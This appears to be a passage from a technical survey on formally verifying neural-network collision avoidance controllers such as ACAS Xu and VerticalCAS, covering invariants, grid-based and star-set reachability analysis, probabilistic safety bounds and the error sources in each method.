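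Katz and colleagues wanted to check that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that regions with one advisory contain no stray inconsistent ones, and that strong turn advisories do not appear when $\tau$ is high. They left it to future work to prove that following the advisories avoids collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties "only sanity checks". In the terms of *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), they form a partial specification, which gives conditions that a correct system must meet, though a system can meet many of them and still be wrong.

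High agreement with the lookup table does not guarantee separation. The HorizontalCAS networks disagree with the table 2.1% of the time overall. If that chance applied independently to each second of a 60-second encounter, about 72% of encounters would contain at least one disagreement. Real disagreements are more likely to cluster where two advisories have nearly equal scores, so some flights may have none and others several. Not every disagreement is a mistake, however. In the 2018 compression work, Julian and colleagues show one simulated encounter in which the network avoids an NMAC by turning the opposite way from the table, and another in which it avoids one by alerting seven seconds earlier.

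Small errors can also compound. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties of verifying such systems. A poor advisory changes the aircraft's position and heading, and which network runs next. Bak and Tran recorded a 76-second flight that used ten of the 45 networks. A proof about one network doesn't constrain what happens when another takes over.

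Finally, a network's inputs can jump even when the aircraft move smoothly. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so when an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other. In another flight from Bak and Tran, the networks had advised "weak left" for 86 seconds when the angle went from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees, a change of almost 359 in the input for a real change of 1.32 degrees. The advisory switched to "strong right" with the aircraft 4,852 ft apart, and an NMAC followed 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause, though they did not rerun the flight without it. The local robustness tests described earlier would not cover this case, because they measure how far the input numbers move, and these two angles are at opposite ends of the range.

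### Violations that do no harm

Conversely, a network can violate a local property and still keep the aircraft apart, because the violation may lie in a state that the system never reaches.

Property 5 is the clearest example because it applies only when an NMAC is already under way. If the system is safe, no flight reaches those states, so the network's output there makes no difference.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour on inputs a network never meets in normal operation. For a controller, those inputs are hard to identify in advance because the states it meets depend on its own earlier advisories. It is still useful to check some states outside the reachable set, because that set depends on the plant model, and a gust of wind or a faulty sensor may put the real aircraft in a state the model excludes.

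### When local checks are enough

Local checks do suffice when they keep the system inside an invariant, a set of states that it never leaves. Let $K$ be a set of encounter states for which three things hold:

- every encounter starts in $K$;
- $K$ contains no NMAC;
- from any state in $K$, the network's advisory keeps the aircraft in $K$ throughout the next second, whatever the intruder does within its assumed limits.

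The aircraft are then in $K$ at the start, still in $K$ one second later, and so on for as long as they fly. The last condition concerns only one decision at a time. To turn it into something a solver can check, first use the plant model to work out which advisories are acceptable in each state:

$$A(s) = \{a : \text{every possible motion from } s \text{ under } a \text{ stays in } K\}$$

The network must then satisfy

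$$\forall s \in K:\; \pi(s) \in A(s)$$

This has the same form as an ordinary open-loop property, but $A(s)$ already contains the flight dynamics, so the solver doesn't have to follow the aircraft through time.

In the head-on example, let $K$ contain the states from which some sequence of turns still gives a miss of at least 500 ft. After five seconds of alternating turns, the aircraft are 6,000 ft apart and the sixth advisory is due. Holding a strong left turn from this point gives a miss of about 625 ft. One more second of "strong right" leaves at most 345 ft, even if the ownship turns hard left for the remaining four seconds. "Clear of conflict" leaves about 485 ft, which is also below 500 ft. Only a left turn is acceptable, so the alternating controller fails the check because it commands "strong right". It passed the original rule because "command a turn" allows any turn, including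 one that makes a 500 ft miss impossible.

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) uses the term "safeability" for the requirement that the system never issue an advisory that leads to a state with no safe advisory left. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checks networks against regions in which each advisory is safe. The check can skip states where every advisory is acceptable. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022), a conference talk, concentrates on the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety.

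Finding $K$ is the difficult part, because it must include every starting state yet leave at least one acceptable advisory everywhere inside it. Its boundary is usually curved, but the solvers work with boxes and linear constraints. A failed check is also inconclusive, because the state that fails may be in $K$ but unreachable, or a different $K$ might have worked.

### A check at the minimum distance

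A study by Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev, summarised in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), shows both the appeal and the limits of checking a boundary. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a Boeing collision avoidance network unrelated to ACAS Xu. The network was not trained to imitate a table but learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with rewards and penalties. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and one output, a turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees per second. Two light aircraft had already flown a controlled test with it.

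The network is supposed to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 m apart. The researchers examined the moment when the distance is exactly 2,000 m and asked whether the network would let it shrink. Let $\beta$ be the direction of the intruder, $\psi$ its heading relative to the ownship, $\omega$ the ownship's turn rate and $\Delta t$ one second. The distance $d$ then changes at the rate

$$\dot d = v_{\text{int}}\cos(\beta-\psi) - v_{\text{own}}\cos(\beta-\omega\,\Delta t)$$

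If the two aircraft have equal speeds and both angles in brackets are between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance between them shrinks exactly when $\omega\,\Delta t > \psi$. This replaces a trigonometric condition with a linear one, which Marabou can handle. The ownship can turn at most 3 degrees in a second, so the researchers considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice can affect whether the distance shrinks.

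They sampled intruder directions between 0 and 180 degrees and found violations at every one. Their explanation is that the training simulations rarely reached this boundary with the aircraft on nearly parallel headings, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there.

The result shows a weakness in the network, but it doesn't show that a flight from a normal starting position would reach one of these states. Even a better network could not maintain "at least 2,000 m apart" as an invariant by itself, because when $\psi$ is below −3 degrees, the distance shrinks whatever the network does. A usable invariant would have to exclude such states, which would force the network to act earlier. The researchers suggest using forward reachability to look for a flight that leads to a violation, and backward reachability to find the earlier states in which a turn could still have prevented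 it.

They also tested six situations in which a pilot would have a clear expectation, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind, and the network met the expectation in only one. According to Cofer, it always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a robustness test, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. The researchers warn that this could make the aircraft oscillate between left and right, much like the alternating controller above.

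### Component and system specifications

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the same gap in more general terms. It defines a verification problem by its system, environment and specification. For robustness, the system is the network and the environment is an attacker who alters its inputs. In collision avoidance, the system is the network together with the ownship, and the environment includes the intruder. The two problems involve the same network, but solving one does not solve the other.

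Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), start from the system's specification and work down to the component. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images. A system-level verifier first replaces the network with two stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. It rules out situations where the car is safe even with the wrong one, because the network's errors don't matter there, and situations where the car crashes even with the right one, because a better network wouldn't help. A component-level tool then searches the remaining situations for images that mislead the network and cause a crash. This avoids the problem with property 5, because an error counts only if it can affect the whole system.

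Păsăreanu and colleagues work in the other direction in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They group similar inputs into clusters and look for regions around them in which the network behaves consistently. They use those regions to write assume-guarantee specifications, which state a property the output must have when the input meets a given condition. The invariant argument fits this form well. The network assumes that the state is in $K$ and guarantees an advisory in $A(s)$. The flight dynamics assume an advisory in $A(s)$ and guarantee that the state one second later is in $K$, so the network's assumption holds again.

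Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for a program containing a network into three lemmas:

1. The network $f$ has a certain property.
2. Any network with that property, once combined with the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs, solves the intended task correctly.
3. Any correct solution to the task makes the whole program meet its specification.

Solvers such as α,β-CROWN prove the first lemma. The jump from −180 to 180 degrees falls under the second lemma, because the surrounding code creates the jump when converting positions into angles. The requirement "command a turn" fails at the third lemma, since the alternating controller meets it and the aircraft still collide. Proving the third lemma for a physical system also requires equations of motion, which Cordeiro and colleagues treat as a separate branch of the field.

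Dividing the proof in this way creates a further risk that the parts will not fit together. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, treat it as an open question whether different techniques applied to different subsystems verify the same property. In collision avoidance, a flight-dynamics proof might cover intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s while the network check covers speeds only up to 1,000 ft/s. Both could be correct, but separation from an intruder at 1,100 ft/s would still not be guaranteed.

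## Forward reachability on a grid of cells

An invariant reduces a safety proof to a check on single decisions, but someone has to find it first. Julian and Kochenderfer compute one by starting from every state in which an encounter can begin and following them all forward, one second at a time. Since there are infinitely many states, they group them into small boxes, or cells, and track which cells the aircraft could be in.

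### The algorithm

1. Cut the state space into cells.
2. For each cell $c$, list the advisories that the network gives somewhere inside it. A network verifier takes the advisories one at a time and answers whether any point in the cell gives that advisory the best score. Those with a "yes" form the set $A_c$.
3. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin. These cells are the first reachable set, $R_0$.
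4. For each marked cell $c$ and each advisory $a$ in $A_c$, use the plant model to bound the region the aircraft could occupy one second later.
5. Mark every cell that this region touches. Together these cells form the next reachable set.
6. If the new set contains an NMAC cell, stop without a proof. If it is the same as the previous set, stop with a proof. Otherwise return to step 4.

The computed set is an over-approximation because step 4 follows every advisory in $A_c$ from the whole cell, and step 5 marks an entire cell even if the region touches only its edge.

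Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Julian and Kochenderfer mainly used ReluVal, a verifier that propagates bounds and splits boxes. Trying random points in each cell can miss an advisory, and a single missed advisory would make the proof invalid. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compared sampling with verifiers on the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 341,523 cells and 100 random points in each, sampling took 173 seconds and missed one action. ReluVal took 73 seconds and missed none. Reluplex took almost 16 hours and, because of its numerical tolerance, reported three actions that occur only just outside the cells concerned.

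### One second of VerticalCAS in numbers

Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $v$ the ownship's vertical rate and $a$ its acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then after one second

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac12 a, \qquad v' = v + a$$

Take the cell with $h$ between 200 and 210 ft and $v$ between 0 and 2 ft/s, and suppose the only possible advisory is "descend at least 1,500 ft/min". The model gives this advisory an acceleration of $-12.2$ ft/s². The new relative altitude then lies between

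$$200 - 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 \text{ ft} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 210 - 0 + 6.1 = 216.1 \text{ ft}$$

and the new vertical rate lies between $-12.2$ and $-10.2$ ft/s.

Some combinations within these limits are impossible. An altitude of 204.1 ft requires the ownship to have started at 2 ft/s, while a rate of $-12.2$ ft/s requires it to have started at 0. Julian and Kochenderfer remove some of these combinations with a third bound, from which the acceleration cancels out:

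$$2h' + v' = 2h - v$$

Here the right-hand side lies between 398 and 420. The impossible corner gives 396, so the bound excludes it.

Now suppose every cell measures 10 ft by 2 ft/s. (Cells in the real grid average about 16 ft by 2 ft/s and are smaller where the aircraft are close in altitude.) The region overlaps two altitude bands (200 to 210 ft and 210 to 220 ft) and two bands of vertical rate ($-14$ to $-12$ ft/s and $-12$ to $-10$ ft/s), so the algorithm marks four cells, up from one a second earlier. The real states still take up only one cell's worth of area, and none is below 204.1 ft, but the next step will start from four full cells that reach down to 200 ft. Neighbouring cells spread into the same places, so the number of marked cells doesn't quadruple every second, but the error does accumulate.

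Smaller cells reduce this error but require more queries. The reduction matters most where the state changes slowly. If the aircraft move less than a cell's width in one second, a cell can overlap its own next region, and the algorithm then keeps it marked forever even if every real aircraft leaves it. In the mountain car problem, the researchers kept dividing such cells until none could reach itself. Some error remained. They proved that the car reaches the top despite disturbances of up to a quarter of its full thrust, but simulations with the worst disturbance at every step suggested that it could cope with almost half.

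### Why a set that stops changing is enough

Let $F$ be the operation that turns one reachable set into the next. If two successive sets are equal, then

$$R_{t+2} = F(R_{t+1}) = F(R_t) = R_{t+1}$$

and every later set is the same. If that set contains no NMAC cell, no later one will. The final set is an invariant like $K$, except that the algorithm has computed it and nobody had to guess it.

The argument requires $F$ to be the same every second, which is true once $\tau$ reaches zero, because $\tau$ then stays there. The computation therefore has to continue after $\tau$ reaches zero. It also has to continue because an intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed can remain directly above or below the ownship indefinitely, so vertical separation at one moment is not enough.

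The sets might also alternate between several patterns without settling. Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for such cycles, since a repeating cycle without an NMAC is an equally valid proof. Because the number of cells is finite, the sequence must eventually repeat, though this could take impractically long. All their collision avoidance computations settled on a single set.

### VerticalCAS

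The VerticalCAS grid has 380 altitude bands between −3,000 and 3,000 ft, 43 bands of vertical rate between −2,500 and 2,500 ft/min, and 40 one-second steps of $\tau$, which makes 653,600 cells. Checking nine advisories for each of nine networks took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 CPU-hours. The researchers' first VerticalCAS proof, which stopped at $\tau = 0$, used Reluplex on slightly smaller networks and took 175 CPU-hours for 32.8 million queries.

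An encounter can begin in any state with 40 seconds left until loss of horizontal separation. At every step, the algorithm adds the highest and lowest altitude bands in case an intruder arrives from far above or below. At $\tau = 0$, the smallest vertical separation in the computed set was 390 ft. The set stopped changing 29 seconds later, so under the model's assumptions the ownship never has a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

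The assumptions are stricter than those used to compute the table. The optimisation can assign a low probability to a slow pilot response, but a proof has to cover everything the model allows, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore began with a fixed acceleration for each advisory, 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. Under "clear of conflict" they allowed any acceleration up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. They then widened all these ranges by $\delta$.

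| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical gap at $\tau = 0$ | Smallest vertical gap in the final set | NMAC ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | none | no |

At $\delta = 5$, the proof allows any acceleration from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² in an ordinary descent. The table was built for 8.33 to about 16.2 ft/s², so the proof covers everything the table's designers assumed about a pilot who is following an alert. It doesn't cover all their assumptions about the rest of the encounter. Under "clear of conflict", they allowed accelerations up to 10.7 ft/s², while the proof allows only up to 8 ft/s². They also let the intruder accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity, while the proof assumes it stays in level flight.

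The failure at $\delta = 6$ may be spurious. The proof applies only to these nine networks, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) later found unsafe advisories in six of eight larger VerticalCAS networks.

### HorizontalCAS

Turns are harder to bound than climbs. The network usually takes the intruder's distance and direction as inputs, and calculating how these change over one second of flight involves square roots and arctangents, for which simple bounds are loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained new networks on the same table, with the intruder's position given as $x$ (distance ahead) and $y$ (distance to the side). This also removes the jump in direction from −180 to 180 degrees when an intruder passes directly behind, although the intruder's relative heading still has a similar jump.

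Even in these coordinates, the region is harder to compute because the axes turn with the ownship. At this model's strong turn rate of 3.5 degrees per second, the ownship moves only about 6 ft sideways in the first second, but an intruder 10,000 ft away shifts by about 610 ft relative to the ownship's nose. The method bounds each term of the equations separately, adds the extremes, rotates the result and encloses it in a box.

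The grid has 74.1 million cells, which are smaller near the NMAC region and on the approaches to it, and it divides the intruder's heading into 360 one-degree bands. One query for each combination of cell, network and advisory, with 40 networks and five advisories, makes 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 CPU-hours.

The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. With exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, the reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after $\tau = 0$, and the proved separation was 1,046 ft. The algorithm checks positions only once a second, but that doesn't matter here because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s. If they are at least 1,046 ft apart at the start and end of a second, they cannot come within about 850 ft in between.

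This proof was much more fragile than the vertical one. Slightly widening the range of turn rates brought an NMAC into the computed set. The heading bands partly explain this. Suppose both aircraft are flying nearly straight, and each may turn by up to 0.2 degrees per second. In one second their relative heading can change by at most 0.4 degrees. If it starts in the band between 0 and 1 degree, it ends between −0.4 and 1.4, so the algorithm marks all three bands that this range touches. After ten seconds the computed headings have spread by 10 degrees on each side, although the actual relative heading could have changed by at most 4 degrees.

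The researchers could have addressed this with smaller cells, but they changed the controller instead. They lowered the penalty for alerting, solved the Markov decision process again and trained new networks, which start turning in more situations. They proved these networks safe with turn rates widened by 0.2 degrees per second. However, the new networks alert more often, which is the nuisance that ACAS X was meant to reduce.

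They also examined how late the system can begin to act, since a second intruder might force the ownship to let the first one get closer. They assumed that no encounter begins within a circle around and ahead of the ownship, and removed those positions from the starting set. The method proved the system safe when the circle extended 11,600 ft ahead and 2,000 ft behind, but an NMAC became reachable when it extended only 10,000 ft ahead. Decisions made farther out don't affect this proof, so a coarser grid might be enough there.

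### Late pilots, inaccurate sensors and capable intruders

The vertical proof assumes that the pilot responds immediately. Julian and Kochenderfer modeled a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any of the last three advisories and recording which sequences of advisories could lead to each cell. With this delay, many NMAC states became reachable.

Their explanation is a cycle of reversals. The ownship is slightly below the intruder, so the network advises a descent. But the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, so the ownship rises above the intruder. A climb is now the better way to avoid a collision, so the network advises a climb just as the pilot begins to follow the advisory to descend. The ownship descends back towards the intruder's altitude, and the cycle starts again.

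A rule outside the network fixed the problem by allowing the system to reverse direction only once. If the network selects a second reversal, the previous advisory continues. When the researchers added a count of reversals to the state and reran the analysis, no NMAC was reachable. Such a rule would fit easily into ACAS X, which already adjusts its scores in flight through online costs. The proof covers only an intruder in level flight. An intruder that changes its own climb or descent might make a second reversal necessary.

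Three seconds is also shorter than the five-second response delay that TCAS assumes when it chooses an advisory, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The ACAS X optimisation treats the delay as random and so gives little weight to long delays if they are rare, whereas the reachability analysis gives full weight to a three-second delay however rare it is.

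Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that sensor error could make the measured position in HorizontalCAS wrong by up to 5% of the distance. They enlarged each cell by that amount before using ReluVal to find which advisories were possible. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, that adds 500 ft on every side. The larger cells made ReluVal about 100 times slower, and the proof failed. Many cells now allowed both "strong left" and "strong right" whatever the previous advisory had been, so in the computation the advisories could keep reversing until an NMAC occurred. They suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or limiting their number in another way, but they did not test either remedy for this case.

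The method also failed when the intruder had the same speed as the ownship. At 185 ft/s, an intruder directly behind the ownship drops back 15 ft every second, which can offset some of the error from marking whole cells. At equal speeds it doesn't drop back, and the computed intruder came closer to the ownship than a real one could.

Finer cells would help with that, but not with an intruder that really can manoeuvre as well as the ownship. The proof must cover every motion the model permits, including those of an intruder that matches each of the ownship's turns and stays on a collision course. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with equal or greater control authority, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC. A proof therefore requires a model that restricts the intruder's motion. Most real intruders are not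 trying to collide, but any limit on how far they may turn or climb is an assumption about aircraft that the system does not control.

### The small-drone version

Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same method to ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020). They trained their networks on the horizontal table of an early prototype, so their results don't apply to the official system, which uses a lookup table.

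The prototype table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB. Fifty networks replace it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and ten values of $\tau$. Each has five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Together they take up 792 kB and give the table's best advisory in 94.4% of states.

The study first tested the networks individually. The researchers grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes, leaving out the borders where the advisory changes. They then used Marabou to measure how much of each box received the same advisory from the network. They excluded five networks that should always give "clear of conflict" and sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of those for the other 45. The median network matched the table in 99.66% of the tested volume, but the worst matched it in only 67.03%, and none matched it everywhere.

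The closed-loop analysis used fixed speeds of 186 ft/s for the drone and 142 ft/s for the intruder. The model again had exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse for a proof. With 34.6 million cells, no NMAC was reachable, and the proved separation when the aircraft reached the same altitude was 1,000 ft. The analysis took about four hours per network on average.

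Irfan and colleagues also ran the analysis on the original table, which earlier studies had used only as the standard for judging networks. They tested two sets of starting conditions. In the first, an intruder could appear far away either horizontally or vertically. In the second, the aircraft started at the same altitude and at the maximum horizontal distance. The figures below are the horizontal separations proved in each case. A separation under 500 ft does not rule out an NMAC.

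| Turn-rate tolerance | Networks, general start | Table, general start | Networks, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3°/s | not reported | not reported | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4°/s | not reported | not reported | 922 ft | 485 ft |
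| 0.5°/s | not reported | not reported | 820 ft | 460 ft |

The method proved the networks safe in every case where it proved the table safe. Irfan and colleagues take this as evidence that compression does not reduce safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each figure is only a lower limit on the real separation. The networks may keep the aircraft farther apart, or the method may add less error when analysing them. The table's limit drops from 1,778 to 541 ft when the tolerance rises by 0.1 degrees per second, which looks more like an effect of the grid than of the aircraft.

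The choice of speeds matters more. The table covers six speeds for the drone and twelve for the intruder, and the proof applies to only one of these 72 combinations, in which the drone is faster. The table includes intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s but drone speeds only up to 472 ft/s, so the drone cannot outrun the intruder in many of the encounters the table was built for.

### More variables and less certain motion

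Covering more speeds would require a larger grid. With ten bands for each aircraft's speed, HorizontalCAS's 74.1 million cells would become 7.4 billion, and the queries alone would take about 23,000 CPU-hours at the earlier rate. In *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, the thesis that grew out of this work, Julian (2020) acknowledges that the method does not scale well with the number of state variables.

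Using small cells only where the advisory changes saves queries. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, start with a single cell that covers the whole region. (Sydney Katz is not the Katz of the Reluplex paper.) Their program splits a cell if its corners receive different advisories. If the corners agree, it runs the verifier and splits the cell if there is a second advisory inside. It stops splitting a cell that has only one advisory or has reached a minimum size. For VerticalCAS networks that also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, this took 656 seconds, against an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid.

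The same researchers also replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Earlier proofs had needed strong assumptions about the aircraft's motion, and with looser assumptions some unlikely sequence of accelerations would probably lead to a collision. Reachability would then report the whole system as unsafe, however small the chance. Their method gives every NMAC cell a probability of 1 and works backwards through the others:

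$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible motion under advisory $a$, and $C_i$ is the set of cells that motion could lead to. Both maximums take the worst case, so $P(c)$ is never lower than the true probability of an NMAC under the model.

Those worst-case choices can make the bound useless. In a test with the intruder descending at 90 ft/s, splitting cells only where advisories changed gave a bound of 1, which any probability satisfies. Also splitting cells whose possible successors had very different probabilities reduced the bound to 0.0305, and further splitting reduced it to 0.0268. The final grid had 12 million cells, about 5% of the number in a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

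The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The intruder could climb, descend and accelerate at random. The ownship responded one second late and, after an alert, accelerated in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For encounters starting 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC was below 0.0605 from every starting state. The worst case was both aircraft descending steeply. If both started in level flight, the bound was 0.0473.

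The 6% chance of an NMAC is an upper bound for the worst starting state with an unusually unreliable pilot. It would be unacceptable as an average over real encounters. The same calculation for the lookup table gave similar, slightly lower probabilities, so much of the risk seems to come from the assumed motion rather than the networks. Katz and colleagues thought more computing could tighten the bound further.

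## Carrying sets of states through the network and the flight dynamics

The grid method checks every cell, including cells that no flight from the chosen starting states would enter. An alternative is to begin with one set of states, for example every encounter with the ownship within 200 ft of a given point, and compute where the whole set goes. One second of flight takes four steps:

1. Convert the aircraft's positions and headings into the network's inputs, which are a distance, two angles and two speeds.
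2. Pass the set of inputs through the network to get a set of scores.
3. Find every advisory that has the best score somewhere in the set.
4. For each of these advisories, move the aircraft forward one second with the plant model.

The result covers only the chosen starting set, and usually only a fixed number of seconds. Its accuracy also depends on how the computer describes the set. A box is easy to store, but a set of positions that starts as a box changes shape when the aircraft turns.

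### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre $c$, some basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and linear constraints on their coefficients:

$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}$$

For example, the square with corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ has centre $(0,0)$, basis vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and constraints that keep $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ between −1 and 1.

An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. Each layer of a network does this before applying its ReLUs. To apply the map to a star, replace $c$ with $Wc + b$ and each $v_i$ with $Wv_i$, and leave the constraints alone. Suppose a layer computes

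$$z_1 = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 2$$

The square becomes a star with centre $(0,2)$ and basis vectors $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. This is exact.

The ReLUs come next. Since $z_2$ lies between 0 and 4 everywhere in the star, its neuron changes nothing. But $z_1 = \alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2$ lies between −3 and 3, so its neuron is on in one part of the star and off in the other. The tool cuts the star in two:

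- Where $\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 \ge 0$, the neuron is on. This piece gets the inequality as an extra constraint and otherwise stays the same.
- Where $\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 \le 0$, the neuron outputs 0. This piece gets the opposite constraint, and the first coordinate of every basis vector becomes 0.

Together, the two pieces contain exactly the possible outputs, but every neuron that can switch may double the number of stars. A tool can avoid the cut by enclosing the ReLU between straight lines, as in linear bound propagation, though this introduces some over-approximation. The star-set tool nnenum tries this first and cuts only when the result is inconclusive.

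Both pieces still use the coefficients of the original square, so any condition on the outputs is also a condition on the inputs. Suppose the two outputs are the scores of advisories A and B, and the network chooses the advisory with the lower score. Where the neuron is on, it chooses A if $\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 \le 2 + \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$, which simplifies to $\alpha_2 \le \tfrac23$. Where the neuron is off, A scores 0 and B's score is never lower. The network therefore chooses A wherever $x_2 < \tfrac23$ and B wherever $x_2 > \tfrac23$, and the tool can cut the original states along the line $x_2 = \tfrac23$.

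Stars also suit the flight dynamics. As Sheikhi and Bak note in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), an aircraft turning at a fixed rate follows linear equations if its state contains the two components of its velocity instead of its heading. For a turn rate $u$, one second of flight gives

$$x' = x + \frac{\sin u}{u}\,v_x - \frac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_y, \qquad v_x' = v_x\cos u - v_y\sin u$$

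with similar equations for $y$ and $v_y$. Once the advisory fixes $u$, every coefficient is a constant, so the star moves through this step without error. The difficult conversion is from positions to the distance and angles that the network takes as inputs, because it involves a square root and an arctangent.

### Zonotopes, Taylor models and linear bounds

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. A tool can find how far it extends in any direction by adding up absolute values, whereas a general star requires a linear program. In the example above, the coefficients in $z_1$ are multiplied by 1 and 2, so $z_1$ extends 3 on each side of its centre. However, a piece cut from a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose the piece in a larger zonotope. CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial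 zonotopes, which can follow curved boundaries because their coefficients can be multiplied together.

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. For instance, if $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, $\sin x$ equals $x - x^3/6$ to within 0.0003. The polynomial records how each later state depends on the starting state, even when that relationship is curved. The error interval does not record this dependence, so it can grow from step to step. The number of terms in the polynomial also rises quickly with the number of variables.

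Linear bounds enclose each quantity between two linear functions, as α,β-CROWN does inside a network. Using them for a whole flight also requires linear bounds on the dynamics, including any sines and products. Linear bounds are looser than a Taylor model where the motion is strongly curved, but a graphics processor can calculate them for many sets at once.

### How the error grows

In a simple example, a system has a single state $x$ that starts between −1 and 1. At each step the controller computes $u = -x/2$ and the state becomes $x + u$, so the true state halves.

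Now suppose a tool computes the ranges of $x$ and $u$ separately and then adds them. At the first step, $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the computed range for the next state is −1.5 to 1.5. The upper limit combines $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, which can't happen because the controller gives $u = -0.5$ when $x = 1$. The computed set grows by half at every step, although the real one shrinks.

Splitting the set reduces the error. If the tool cuts the starting range into four pieces, the top piece runs from 0.5 to 1. On that piece, $u$ lies between −0.5 and −0.25, so the next state lies between 0 and 0.75. The tool can also reduce the error by keeping the link between state and control as a formula. Suppose it can prove only that $u$ is within 0.1 of $-x/2$. Substituting this into the dynamics before computing any range gives a next state within 0.1 of $x/2$.

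| Step | True limit | Link dropped | Link dropped, four pieces per step | Link kept, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.59 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Using four pieces makes the computed set smaller but quadruples the computation, and the number of pieces multiplies when there are several state variables.

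Rotation causes a similar error, called the wrapping effect. Seen from an ownship in a strong turn, a square of possible intruder positions rotates by 3 degrees every second. If the tool encloses the rotated set in a new upright box each second, the box grows 5.1% wider each time. After 30 seconds it is about 4.4 times as wide as the original square, although the real square has turned 90 degrees and is upright again at its original width. Stars and zonotopes avoid this error because rotation is an affine map, which they represent exactly.

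In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the growth for a simulated rover steered by a network with two layers of 128 neurons. They used NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, and enclosed the set in a box after every step. NNV's unsafe region was 1.86 times as large as the one from their own method after half a second, and 3.17 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Without the boxes, the ratio after one second was 2.04 instead of 2.38, but the number of sets grew too fast for the calculation to continue much beyond one second.

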